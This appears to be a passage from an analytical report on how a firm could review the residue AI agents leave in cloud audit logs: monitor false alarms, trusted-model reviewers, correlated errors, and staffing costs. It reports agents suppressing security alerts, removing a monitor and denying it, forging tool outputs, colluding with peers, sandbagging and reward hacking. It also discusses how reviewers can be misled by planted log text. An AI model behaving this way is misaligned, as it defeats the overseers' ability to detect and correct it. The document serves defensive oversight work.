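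When bad runs are rare, most alerts are false alarms. Anthropic found three incidents when it searched 141,006 evaluation runs. Suppose a monitor flags one run from each incident and 1% of the harmless runs. It would produce about 1,410 false alarms and three real alerts, so about one alert in 470 would be real. The incidents comprised six runs, and a monitor that flagged all six would raise the share of real alerts to one in 236. The table shows how this share depends on the false-alarm rate if the monitor flags one run from each incident.

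| False-alarm rate | False alarms in 141,006 runs | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14,100 | One in 4,700 |
| 1% | 1,410 | One in 470 |
| 0.1% | 141 | One in 48 |
| 0.01% | 14 | About one in 6 |

More generally, if *p* is the share of runs that are bad, *D* the share of bad runs the monitor flags and *F* its false-alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are real = *pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

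In tests by Zhang and colleagues, more than half of the runs were harmful, and 59 of the tuned system's 63 alerts, or 94%, were real. That share would be much lower where harmful runs are rare. If the firm in the running example had the same detection and false-alarm rates, and one bad reset among its 200 each day, it would get about 12 false alarms a day, and only one alert in 17 would be real. With one bad reset a month, about one alert in 490 would be real.

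Those estimates depend on a false-alarm rate that Zhang and colleagues measured from only four false alarms in 68 harmless runs. The data are consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 14%. On a separate set of validation runs the rate was 24.2%, which would give the firm 48 false alarms a day. The harmless runs in that set repeatedly drew suspicious ratings, so the rate seems to depend heavily on the kind of work agents do. A firm should measure the rate on its own agents before planning staff time around it.

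False alarms take time to clear, and they also leave reviewers once again looking for a rare target. If one alert in 470 is real, real alerts are about five times rarer than the targets in the hardest condition of the baggage experiment, and reviewers are likely to miss some. Reducing false alarms may therefore help people recognise the real alerts, as well as giving them fewer to read.

Raising the alert threshold is the simplest way to reduce false alarms, but it usually increases misses. OpenAI's March monitor produced 1,000 moderate alerts over "tens of millions" of runs. Even if that means only 20 million, the rate is one alert per 20,000 runs, or about seven in a search of 141,006 runs. Without a miss rate, nobody can tell whether alerts were rare because the monitor classified runs accurately or because it missed bad ones.

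A firm that tunes its own system also has to decide how many false alarms one extra detection is worth. The score that Zhang and colleagues used gives equal weight to a percentage point of detection and a percentage point of false alarms. Suppose a change to the rules raised the detection rate by five points and the false-alarm rate by four. The score would rise if the token cost stayed the same, but in a set like Anthropic's, the change would add about 5,640 false alarms and find, on average, 0.15 more incidents. The firm could keep the method but multiply the false-alarm term by a larger number.

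A second check also removes false alarms, though often fewer than its test results suggest. If it cleared 95% of the 1,410 false alarms, about 70 would remain. But the harmless runs flagged by the first check probably look unusual, and a second model reading the same text may flag them for the same reason. A check that uses different evidence should help more. When an alert concerns a new key, for example, software can look up whether the key still exists and whether the task authorised it. If the key is gone, it isn't residue, and the firm can close that part of the alert without human review, though someone may still need to find out what the agent did with the key.

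### From transcripts to infrastructure logs

To use any of these methods on audit logs, the firm would first have to make the rules far more selective. In the OpenAgentSafety test, the model audited about eight actions per run when it checked every one, and the tuned rules cut this by 71%. The same cut would leave about 5,700 of the 20,000 events before each reset, or 1.1 million audits a day. At the roughly 6,300 tokens per audit that Zhang and colleagues recorded, that is about 7 billion tokens a day. If the rules selected only the 100 or so events before each reset that create credentials, grant access or schedule jobs, the firm would need 20,000 audits and about 125 million tokens a day. Judging each of the 30 changed resources once, with its history, would take 6,000 audits a day.

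The model would also need information that a transcript contains and a log doesn't. In the systems that Zhang and colleagues and OpenAI describe, the auditing model can read the agent's task or its reasoning. A log entry for the second key has neither, so the firm would have to supply the task and the list of authorised changes. It would also have to put the entries in order and work out which belong to the same agent before applying a rule about sequences. With shared accounts, the safest grouping is again by resource.

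OpenAI's layer 3 compares transcripts with network logs and telemetry, but it mostly receives cases that earlier layers flagged from the transcript or the model's internal activity. If a script created a second key and nothing in the transcript looked wrong, the case might never reach layer 3. A firm looking for residue would do better to start triage with the log and the inventory, then use the transcript to learn why the agent made a change.

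No published study seems to have tested this whole arrangement on cloud audit logs. Zhang and colleagues and Nagarajan and colleagues used transcripts. Alamdari and colleagues used action logs, which are closer in form to audit logs, but theirs came from simulated deliveries, cooking and science tasks. These results are a good reason to try triage on audit logs, but the published miss and false-alarm rates may not apply there.

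The firm could run a small test itself by planting harmless keys, jobs and permission changes before some resets and recording the stage at which the system loses any of them. If it planted 60 items of one kind and triage delivered all of them to a person, the miss rate for that kind would probably be below 5%. The result would apply only to the kinds of residue the firm planted.

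## What delegating the review to a trusted model risks

When a model decides which records people open, the firm relies on the model's judgment about all the others. If the model reading the sales-export agent's log rates the second key as routine, nobody looks at the key before the reset.

A trusted model is one whose operators have grounds to believe that it won't deliberately mislead them. The firm also needs two other properties, and a reviewer can have any of the three without the others:

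- The model is not disposed to mislead. If it notices that nobody approved the second key, it reports this.
- The model is able enough to understand the logs. An honest model will still pass the key if it doesn't know that the logged request returns a working credential.
- The model is independent of the agent, so whatever went wrong with the agent is unlikely to have affected the reviewer too.

The reviewer's independence from the agent depends on whether they share any of four things: weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model responds), training (the data and methods that produced the weights), context (as when the reviewer continues the agent's own session) and credentials (as when it logs in through the same account). The firm settles the first two when it picks a model. The table leaves out context and credentials because the firm controls them whichever model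 it picks.

| Reviewer | Disposition | Ability | Independence in weights and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| An older, weaker model from the agent's developer | More experience to judge it by, but no guarantee | Lower, especially on long or complicated logs | Different weights, partly shared training |
| A second copy of the agent's model | The same as the agent's, including any fault the review is looking for | The same as the agent's | None |
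| Another company's leading model | Depends on the company | Similar | Different weights, probably overlapping training |

None of the three clearly has every property. Another company's model seems the best option, but a different developer doesn't guarantee honesty. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, measures how often models take illegitimate shortcuts on their tasks. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports the center's estimated probabilities of cheating as 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, and 75% or more for Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. Reviewing is also a task with shortcuts, since a model could claim to have read 20,000 events after reading 2,000. A model that fakes its own work might still report accurately on another's, however.

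Credentials belong in the definition because even a perfect reviewer is little use if the agent can disconnect it, as two incidents at OpenAI in October 2026 illustrate. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol suppressed security alerts during an internal testing task on 3 October, and that an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed a safety monitor while copying existing code on 6 October. In the first case the monitor kept recording its findings, but no human received an alert. In the second, Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) recounts that the agent denied removing the monitor when the user asked directly. Both agents were doing ordinary engineering work and had interpreted routine instructions as permission. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation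 yet.

Help Net Security also reports that OpenAI's agents have several times started workloads that ran without monitoring, though the agents themselves were still monitored. Such a workload can outlive the agent that started it. OpenAI has since given the automated reviewer of its internal coding agents specific instructions to block attempts to disable monitoring. That reviewer was already supposed to block attempts to get around security measures, so more specific instructions may not be enough. The firm in the running example would be safer if its agents' credentials couldn't change the reviewer's settings, its list of alert recipients or the rules for monitoring new workloads.

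### Strong reviewers and independent ones

People who work on monitoring disagree about whether to accept a less independent monitor in exchange for a more capable one. The disagreement came up in public comments on OpenAI's March 2026 description of its monitor, which ran on one of the company's most powerful models at the time. A commenter asked what would happen if that model started scheming, meaning that it pursued hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. It might not report itself, and people monitor models because they don't fully trust them.

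The post's author, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, agreed that collusion was a concern and that the company should measure it. But on balance the author favoured using mainly the most powerful models, because the misalignment OpenAI saw was mostly an obsession with completing the task or appearing to complete it. The author added that several monitors, including older models, review every run. So OpenAI already used a mix of models, and the remaining disagreement was about which model should do most of the reviewing.

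Cost alone doesn't determine whether an older or a newer model should do the review. One commenter expected older models to be a cheap addition, but another pointed out that recent models can cost less per token than their predecessors. Developers often train small, cheap versions of a new model to imitate its outputs (distillation), so these versions could inherit its faults.

Whether a copy of the same model is a suitable reviewer depends on why agents misbehave. A copy is a poor choice if models tend to protect one another. But if an agent makes a second key only to finish its own task faster, a reviewing copy with a different task gains nothing by hiding the key. The July 2026 incident gives some support to the idea that models protect one another. Greenblatt and two METR investigators found that agents frequently helped "peers" with no benefit to their own tasks, and that some gave up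 their own remaining chance of success to run experiments for the group. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. However, those agents shared a predicament and had no instructions to report anything, so a reviewer explicitly told to look for misconduct may behave quite differently.

The investigation was a partial test of delegating review to a model, because its analysts were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and nearly all the rest ran on an unreleased research model. The investigators didn't notice Sol lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have detected it. They also worried that reading the transcripts might make collusion more salient to the analysts and so make them less independent.

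OpenAI's author's second argument for strong monitors was that models' written reasoning was so easy to follow that a monitor should be able to see an agent planning an evasion. This argument has weakened since March. Wright (2026), in *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks’*, quotes OpenAI's documentation as reporting a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, compared with earlier models. Audit logs never contained any reasoning, so a reviewer examining what an agent left behind has to work without it anyway.

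The case for an independent reviewer is probably stronger for residue than for transcripts. Checking whether a new key is on a written list of authorised changes takes much less ability than working out what an agent intended over millions of tokens. The firm could give this check to an older or unrelated model and keep its strongest model for scripts, shared policies and other changes that are hard to interpret.

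### How a capable reviewer gets things wrong

A model's good general reputation also doesn't establish that it can review logs reliably. During METR's investigation, one analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data while making a draft figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysts also tended to accept the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with an innocent-looking description to a private Hugging Face repository. The analyst's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analyst check the case, and it suggested that the first may have overstated the problem because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. A reviewer of residue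 could make the same mistake by treating one agent's approval of another agent's key as authorisation.

The agents' compressed private language also caused trouble. For example, they called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its answer by illegitimate means. The investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a project until their third visit, when they learned it was an agent's name. A model that sorted messages by purpose could not reliably separate attempts to alter transcripts from attempts to trick the scorer, so the investigators merged the two categories. Rebuilding the context in which agents had written and read each message improved the sorting, but the investigators still couldn't explain some phrases.

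The investigators believe a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. But people could not have read that much material in the six days available, so the realistic alternative was a much smaller investigation.

### When two reviewers miss the same items

A natural remedy for one model's errors is to add a second model and investigate anything that either flags. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same things. Let *m* be the share of harmful items that each reviewer misses, and write 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The correlation *ρ* between the two reviewers' results is their covariance, which is the share that both miss minus *m*², divided by the variance, *m*(1 − *m*). Rearranging gives

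share that both miss = *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

If each reviewer misses 10%, the results are as follows.

| Correlation between misses | Harmful items that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 7.75% |
| 1 (identical) | 10% |

If two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful items and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second catches a little under half of the items the first missed. An independent second reviewer with the same miss rate would catch nine-tenths of them. An independent reviewer that missed 55% of harmful items would do as much good as the correlated one, since in both cases 5.5% of harmful items would get past both reviewers.

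Adding more models may not help much. Suppose the correlation of 0.5 arises because all models miss the same 5.26% of harmful items, and each independently misses 5% of the rest. Two models then jointly miss 5.5% of harmful items, three miss 5.28%, and adding more cannot bring the rate below 5.26%.

Agreement between the reviewers can also hide the problem. If there are 100 harmful items, each reviewer finds 90, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, then on average they have 85.5 finds in common and find 94.5 items between them. A standard way to estimate the total from two overlapping searches is to multiply the two counts and divide by the overlap, which gives 94.7. The firm would conclude that the reviewers had missed almost nothing, when they had missed 5.5 items. The estimate assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent, so it fails when they are correlated, which is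 the case the firm is worried about.

Several studies have found that language models share errors, though none used audit logs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable, even after correcting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and harder questions didn't explain it. If the trend continues, the most capable models available will also be among the most likely to make the same mistakes as each other.

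It is less clear whether using another company's model avoids the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially higher correlation between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, which is a reason to change supplier. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. The first result comes partly from measuring how often two models chose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. The second comes from models judging which of two responses is better. Reviewing a log is closer to judging, so the second result is probably more relevant.

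*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of automated judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at high effort, and passing cases from one kind of judge to the other brought only small gains. One possible cause was that the human raters followed unstated conventions. The firm can easily fix this part of the problem by writing down its own conventions, such as whether a task that needs "a key" authorises replacing a lost one.

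A larger gain should come from a check that doesn't read text, such as software that compares the inventory with an approved baseline. It won't share a language model's blind spots, though it will miss other things, such as a note inside an approved bucket. Independent checks also produce more false alarms in total, because fewer of their false alarms overlap. If one reviewer wrongly flags 1% of the firm's 6,000 changed resources a day, it produces 60 false alarms. Two such reviewers would produce about 90 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5, and about 119 if their errors were independent.

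### Reviewers that go easy on the agent

A reviewer may also be lenient without intending to mislead anyone. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models judge an action as safer and more correct when they believe they took it themselves than when the same action is unattributed. The effect was strongest for actions a model had just generated, and weaker for those of other models or people. So asking the sales-export agent just before its reset whether it left anything behind is about the least reliable way to use a model as a reviewer. Its answer may still provide useful leads, but if it says it left nothing, that is weak evidence that nothing remains.

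Starting a new session and describing the actions neutrally should reduce this bias but may not remove it, because the pattern suggests that models recognise their own output in some way even when nobody tells them it is theirs. Audit logs probably help, since the cloud provider writes most of each entry and little of the agent's style remains.

Deliberate leniency is harder to detect. A reviewer that understands the second key and passes it anyway produces the same verdict as one that doesn't understand it. The reviewer's reasoning might reveal the leniency, but *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when reasoning is the main clue. A second reviewer from another developer makes a coordinated cover-up less likely, and test items with known answers can reveal a reviewer that passes too much.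 But a model that can tell tests from real work could be strict only on the tests, and the second reviewer might be lenient for its own reasons.

### Log text that works as an instruction

Language models receive both their instructions and the material they review as text, and they sometimes confuse the two. The provider writes most fields in an audit log, but the agent may choose the names, tags and descriptions of resources. A transcript contains much more text written by the agent or an outside website. If the reviewing model treats some of this text as an instruction, it may skip or approve a record. In the March discussion, OpenAI's author listed attempts to instruct the monitor this way among the things the company had to watch for.

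The text can have this effect by making a factual claim rather than giving a command. Anthropic's monitor overlooked most of the malicious-package run because the agent kept describing its environment as a simulation.

The firm could have ordinary software mask the fields that agents control and let the reviewer return only a fixed set of verdicts. It could also withhold permission to approve or delete anything, so that a misled reviewer can't do direct damage. But the reviewer could still return the wrong verdict, which may be all an attacker wants. Masking would also hide evidence, including the sentence in the sales-export bucket that addresses the next agent. As a compromise, the firm could run the review twice, once with the agent's text and once without, and have a person look whenever the verdicts differ. This roughly doubles the cost, and it still fails if both runs miss the problem.

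### Records that are already false

A reviewer can have all three properties and still be wrong because the record is false. METR's investigators found at least 96 transcripts with false tool outputs, which is the source of the 7% figure. Their first search for deception missed them. A later search specifically for tampering found the 96 but missed some others, including false outputs by the agent that had founded the message board, so the investigators expected the true number to be somewhat higher.

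The false outputs they did find were only small tests, but the tests succeeded, so a firm can't assume that agents will stop there.

The remedy is to base the review on records the agent can't alter or erase. Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* describes a theoretical model by the economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden, in which an agent chooses whether to break a rule and how much effort to put into hiding it. If the agent can easily erase all the evidence, increasing the penalties doesn't guarantee detection. The model describes incentives and doesn't measure how real agents behave, but it is consistent with the simpler point that a reviewer can't find evidence that has been erased.

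Comparing each transcript with the cloud audit log would catch many false outputs, such as when the transcript contains a harmless command but the log records a new key. It wouldn't help with actions that the log omits by default, such as writing a file. Transcripts can also be incomplete even if nobody has falsified them. The investigators estimated that resets of the agents' containers (the isolated environments they ran in) had wiped 3% to 4% of the activity they wanted to study. A firm would do well to copy transcripts elsewhere while the agent runs, so that the reset can't erase them.

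### When people stop checking

The investigators knew their analysts were unreliable and tried to check their work by hand. But the analysts produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and left out the most important findings. The investigators write that they "had to defer to these agents to a substantial extent". Hall and Thompson (2026) start from the same problem in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* and note that OpenAI raised the investigators' processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute over the three visits. At the higher limit, models could read more than a million times as fast as a person.

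The investigation, in which three experts were overwhelmed for six days, is thin evidence that staff would grow complacent over a year. But simple arithmetic gives some reason to expect it. Suppose the firm's reviewing model wrongly passes one harmful item a month, out of roughly 180,000 changed resources. Staff who re-read 100 of the passed items every day would come across such an error about once every five years. Long before then, they would reasonably conclude that re-reading is a waste of time.

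The firm could set a daily quota for re-reading that doesn't depend on how much anyone trusts the model. It could also have staff record their own verdict before they see the model's, and require the model to link each claim to the original record. These rules ensure that people keep checking, but not that they pay attention. Someone who has seen nothing wrong in thousands of items may miss a rare problem, like the volunteers who searched for rare tools in baggage.

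### Estimating what the reviewer misses

The harmless test items that staff plant to check triage can also measure a reviewer's miss rate. If staff plant 200 items in a month and the reviewer misses 12, the estimated miss rate is 6%, and the true rate is plausibly between about 3% and 10%. Neither the agents nor the reviewer can have access to the list of planted items, and staff have to remove every item afterwards so that the test leaves no residue.

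Miss rates can differ widely between kinds of misconduct. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports on a study in which models reviewing agents' logs caught about 98% of reward hacking, where an agent earns credit without doing the task as intended. They caught only 71% to 81% of sandbagging, where an agent deliberately performs below its ability, and all of the sandbagging cases were synthetic. An operator that tested only for reward hacking would have estimated a miss rate of about 2%, while the models missed 19% to 29% of sandbagging.

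METR's investigators ran a similar test on timestamps. Their transcripts didn't record a time for every action, so they estimated the missing times from moments when an agent had seen a clock. To check the method, they hid about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and compared each with its estimate. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. But known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered stretches where estimating was easy. The worst error was about nine hours, and the investigators warn that estimates in sparse stretches may also be hours off. Planted residue has the same weakness if staff mainly plant items that are easy to think of.

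The other method is to have people re-read a random sample of what the reviewer passed, as they would for a filter. This can catch real residue, including kinds that nobody thought to plant, but it works poorly when errors are rare. If the reviewing model flagged nine harmful items in a month and passed one, staff who re-read 3,000 passed items would have less than a 2% chance of seeing the one it missed. If they found nothing, then by the rule of three there could still be up to 180 missed items, which means the model could have missed up to 95% of the harmful items. The firm can narrow this range by sampling mainly new credentials and permission changes, where a miss would do the most harm.

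Re-reading also relies on the second reader being right. In August, METR's investigators searched their early set of transcripts for the agents that had written 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, and found three. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts in more detail and found six, so the first search had missed at least half. The firm could have two people separately read a few of the same items to see how often they disagree.

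Neither method fully tests whether the reviewer would catch an agent that is trying to hide something. Staff plant items that resemble problems they know about, whereas such an agent would choose whatever it expected the reviewer to pass. Random re-reading covers the agent's real work, but the person sees the same disguised or incomplete record as the model. In Gans and Holden's model, more frequent audits deter some violations and give the remaining violators more reason to conceal theirs. A test that was realistic before the firm strengthened its reviews might therefore be too easy afterwards. The firm should treat the measured miss rate as a probable minimum for deliberately concealed problems.

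A separate team that fully understands how the reviewer works could test it harder by trying to hide harmless residue from it. The team's success rate would still depend on its ingenuity, which may differ from an agent's.

Failed attempts at concealment provide some further evidence about whether other attempts succeeded. METR's investigators couldn't rule out that an agent had altered its transcript without leaving a trace. They thought it unlikely, partly because they would have expected to see attempts that went further than the small tests they found but fell short of perfect erasure. The firm could likewise look for clumsy attempts, such as a copied tag or a misleading name. This works best when many agents try and some do it badly, so it offers little protection against a single agent that succeeds the first time.

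## How reviewer effort grows with agent activity and reset frequency

Busier agents and more frequent resets both add to reviewers' work, but how much they add depends on the kind of check. A firm that has enough reviewers for a check today may not have enough once its agents do ten times as much. The calculations below for the running example are illustrative and depend heavily on the assumed time per item.

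### A cost formula for each check

Let *R* be the number of resets a day and *E* the number of log events before each one. The daily staff time is then:

- *R* × *E* × *t* for full human reading, where *t* is the time to read one event.
- *R* × *n* × *t* for sampling, where *n* is the number of events staff read before each reset.
- *R* × (*s* + *u* × *c*) for inventory comparison, where *s* is the fixed time to set up a comparison and sign it off, *u* is the number of unexplained changes and *c* is the time to settle one.
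- *R* × *E* × *f* × *a* for triage, where *f* is the share of events that raise an alert and *a* is the time to clear an alert. When misconduct is rare, nearly all alerts are false, so *f* is practically the false-alarm rate.

Full reading and triage take time in proportion to the number of events, while sampling takes time in proportion to the number of resets. Inventory comparison takes some time for each reset and more for each unexplained change. Suppose the firm resets its agents 400 times a day instead of 200 while they do the same total work, so each reset follows 10,000 events instead of 20,000. Full reading and triage take as long as before, because the total number of events hasn't changed. Sampling takes twice as long if staff still read 500 events per reset, though each sample now covers 5% of its log instead of 2.5%. For inventory comparison, the set-up time doubles, but staff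 have about the same number of changes to settle.

### The running example

The table assumes ten seconds to read an event, two minutes to resolve a changed resource and ten minutes to clear an alert. It excludes set-up time and assumes that reviewers work eight hours a day without a break.

| Check | Staff time per reset | Reviewers for 200 resets a day | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full human reading | 56 hours | 1,389 | Anything the log omits, and events the readers don't recognise |
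| Reading 500 random events | 83 minutes | 35 | A lone bad event, 97.5% of the time |
| Inventory comparison, with staff settling all 30 changes | 1 hour | 25 | Resources created and deleted between listings, notes in approved buckets, residue already in the baseline |
| Inventory comparison, with 27 of the 30 changes already authorised | 6 minutes | 2.5 | The same, plus anything that a loosely worded authorisation covers |
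| Triage with a 0.1% false-alarm rate per event | 3 hours 20 minutes | 83 | Harmful events that the software rates as harmless |
| Triage with a 0.006% false-alarm rate per event | 12 minutes | 5 | The same, and probably more of them because of the higher alert threshold |

Inventory comparison takes fewer people than reading 500 events, and it would find an unused second key that the sample would nearly always miss. It takes the least reviewer time when software can match most changes to a written list of what each task authorised. But writing those lists, at two minutes per task, adds 400 minutes a day, or most of another person's working day.

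### What the model costs

If each event is 300 tokens, a model that reads everything before a reset processes 6 million tokens per reset, or 1.2 billion a day across the firm. Prices vary widely between models. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, the reading costs $6 per reset and $1,200 a day, and at $5 it costs $30 per reset and $6,000 a day. The earlier estimate of $100 a day for reading the log assumed about a tenth of the $1 price. The model's written answers, and any instructions it has to reread with each batch of events, would cost extra.

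Staff time costs much more than the model's reading. Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026), in *From Hype to ROI*, put the cost of an entry-level security analyst in the United States at about $59 an hour, including benefits and payroll taxes. With a 0.1% false-alarm rate, clearing the alerts from one reset would cost about $198, 33 times the $6 spent on reading. A free model would reduce the total by only 3%. A model that cost $30 per reset but halved the false alarms would save about $75 per reset overall.

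Casoria and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about security teams in general. In their simulations, profitability depended mainly on how much work a model could do without supervision, provided it was accurate enough to trust. The model's price mattered less. Most of the configurations they tested lost money.

They also give a formula for the time a person needs when a model helps with a task. If *A* is the share of tasks the model gets right, *q* the fraction of the usual time a person needs when it is right, and *b* the extra work when it is wrong, then

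time with the model = usual time × [*A* × *q* + (1 − *A*) × (1 + *b*)].

Suppose a correct analysis cuts a ten-minute alert to seven minutes, and an incorrect one adds 20% to the usual time. A model that is right 90% of the time brings the average down to 7.5 minutes, so the firm would need 63 reviewers instead of 83. At 70% accuracy, the model saves only 1.5 minutes per alert, and below 40% it makes the work slower. Helping reviewers with each alert therefore saves much less than raising fewer alerts. The formula assumes that reviewers notice and redo every wrong answer. Casoria and colleagues account for undetected errors separately, and for residue these errors could matter more than review time, since a key the model wrongly clears may stay in the account for months.

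OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates the computing overhead of monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, meaning the computing power used to run the models. It adds that the overhead varies substantially between training and evaluation workloads. The figure doesn't include the people who respond to alerts. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers and didn't disclose what share of its total compute it monitors. The estimate dates from August, when the system covered mainly training and evaluations that used tools. By November, OpenAI was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external deployment settings, so the percentage may have changed.

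A 20% overhead grows in proportion to what the agents do and doesn't depend on how often anyone resets them. That figure is hard to apply to audit logs. If the reviewing model costs as much per token as the agent's, reading 6 million tokens of log adds 20% only if the agent processed 30 million tokens. If the agent processed 3 million, reading the log would cost twice as much as the work. OpenAI presumably limits its overhead by having its probes decide what the larger models read, and the firm could use fixed rules for the same purpose.

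### Ten times the activity

If the agents become ten times as active, the reviewer effort needed for inventory comparison depends on whether they also leave ten times as many changes behind. The table shows the number of reviewers needed in both cases, still with 200 resets a day.

| Check | Now | 200,000 events and 30 changes per reset | 200,000 events and 300 changes per reset |
|---|---|---|---|
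| Full human reading | 1,389 | 13,889 | 13,889 |
| Reading 500 random events | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Reading a random 2.5% of events | 35 | 347 | 347 |
| Inventory comparison, with staff settling every change | 25 | 25 | 250 |
| Inventory comparison, with nine in ten changes authorised | 2.5 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Triage with a 0.1% false-alarm rate | 83 | 833 | 833 |
| Triage with a 0.006% false-alarm rate | 5 | 50 | 50 |

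Reading 500 events takes as much work as before but now covers a tenth as much of the log, so the chance of finding a lone bad event falls from 2.5% to 0.25%. Inventory comparison takes no extra work and loses no coverage if the agents are only retrying steps or reading more files. If they are taking on ten times as many projects, the number of changes will probably rise too. Having the model read the log now costs $12,000 a day, still less than the roughly $24,000 that 50 reviewers would cost at $59 an hour. To keep using only five reviewers for triage, the firm would have to reduce its false-alarm rate to 0.0006%, or one event in about 167,000.

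*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the limit on reviewers as an inequality. If *V* items need review, each takes time *L* to review properly, and reviewers have total time *C*, they can review everything properly only if *V* × *L* ≤ *C*. Otherwise they can cover only a fraction *C*/(*VL*) of the items. Five people provide 40 hours a day, but the alerts from triage with a 0.1% false-alarm rate take 667 hours to review, so the team could properly review only 6% of them. They would have to ignore the rest or give each alert about 36 seconds.

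Evidence from programming suggests that organisations let review coverage fall. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined proposed code changes in the public projects of 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and this share stayed roughly constant after coding agents arrived. For "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. AI-written changes also had a lower review rate overall, typically by about eight percentage points, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. The decline may therefore have more to do with how a few very active people work than with AI-written code itself. These figures cover code reviews, and nobody seems to have published a similar series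 for audit logs.

Giving tired reviewers more to read can also make the outcome worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard for a coding agent that sends a person five actions a day to review with one that sends 500. In its tests and model, safety was highest when the guard sent only some of the actions, because the reviewer became less reliable as the number grew. The firm should therefore consider how each alert affects reviewers' reliability, even when it has enough staff to open it.

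*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a limit on each reviewer's load in advance. If the load exceeded the limit, the operator would slow the agents down, pause the low-priority ones or add reviewers. The paper also suggests measuring what reviewers catch when they have plenty of time, and again under a normal workload. If the firm's staff found 95% of planted keys in a quiet test and 70% on an ordinary afternoon, the workload would probably explain much of the difference.

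### How long an alert takes

Ten minutes per alert is at the low end of published estimates. Casoria and colleagues assume 10 minutes for a low-severity alert, 30 for a medium one and 60 for a high one, based on practitioners' experience. With their mix of severities, alerts that reach an analyst take about 20 minutes on average, which would raise the number of reviewers from 83 to about 167. *SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) puts the time for one high-severity alert at 10 to 20 minutes, based on a study with ten security practitioners. That figure comes from investigations of system logs, which resemble audit logs more than transcripts do.

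Other estimates are several times higher. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) describes a survey of 250 security professionals by the vendor Prophet Security, in which the average investigation took 75 minutes. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* adds that respondents who used AI reported an average reduction of about a third in investigation time. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) suggests how both 10 and 75 minutes could be right. It allowed 10 minutes for a junior analyst's first look and another two hours for the half of alerts that went to a senior colleague, for an average of 70 minutes and a cost of about $80 per alert.

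A Ponemon Institute survey is hard to reconcile with a figure of 75 minutes per investigation. According to TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026), the average organisation surveyed received 4,330 alerts a day, had seven people to handle them and investigated 37%. That is about 230 investigations per person per day, or two minutes each in an eight-hour shift. At 75 minutes each, the same investigations would take about 250 people. Crogl, which sells AI software for this work, paid for the survey, but a sponsor's interest doesn't explain a gap this large. Perhaps software closes many of the alerts. Casoria and colleagues also warn that most industry figures measure elapsed time, including the hours an alert spends waiting, rather than the time a person spends working on it. The firm would do better to time its own staff.

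Some of the work that doesn't fit into the day is never done. Prophet Security's respondents left an average of 28% of alerts uninvestigated, and 60% of them said that such an alert had later become a serious incident. Vendors have a reason to publicise the 60% figure, and it doesn't show how many ignored alerts were harmless.

Automated investigation could reduce staff time considerably. Li and colleagues built a system that traces an alert back through system logs to its origin in under four minutes, for less than $0.10 per case. At a major internet company, it handled 53,849 real alerts. Staff checked ten cases a day, about 2% of the total, and judged over 96% of those investigations successful. At the same price, the firm in the running example could investigate its 4,000 daily false alarms for at most $400, and staff could check 2% of the results in about 13 hours. That would take two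 reviewers instead of 83, plus time for the alerts that the system passed to staff.

That saving depends on keeping the spot checks. The company's previous tool reported a much higher success rate than the 64.7% that human auditors found, mainly because it wrote plausible but false accounts. An unsuccessful investigation also creates more work later. About 40% of the alerts that Li and colleagues studied recurred frequently, some for more than a week, probably because nobody had found and removed the original cause. The normal rate is probably lower, because they deliberately included many cases that the old tool handled badly. Residue that reviewers fail to remove could keep raising alerts in the same way.

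### Why delay grows faster than workload

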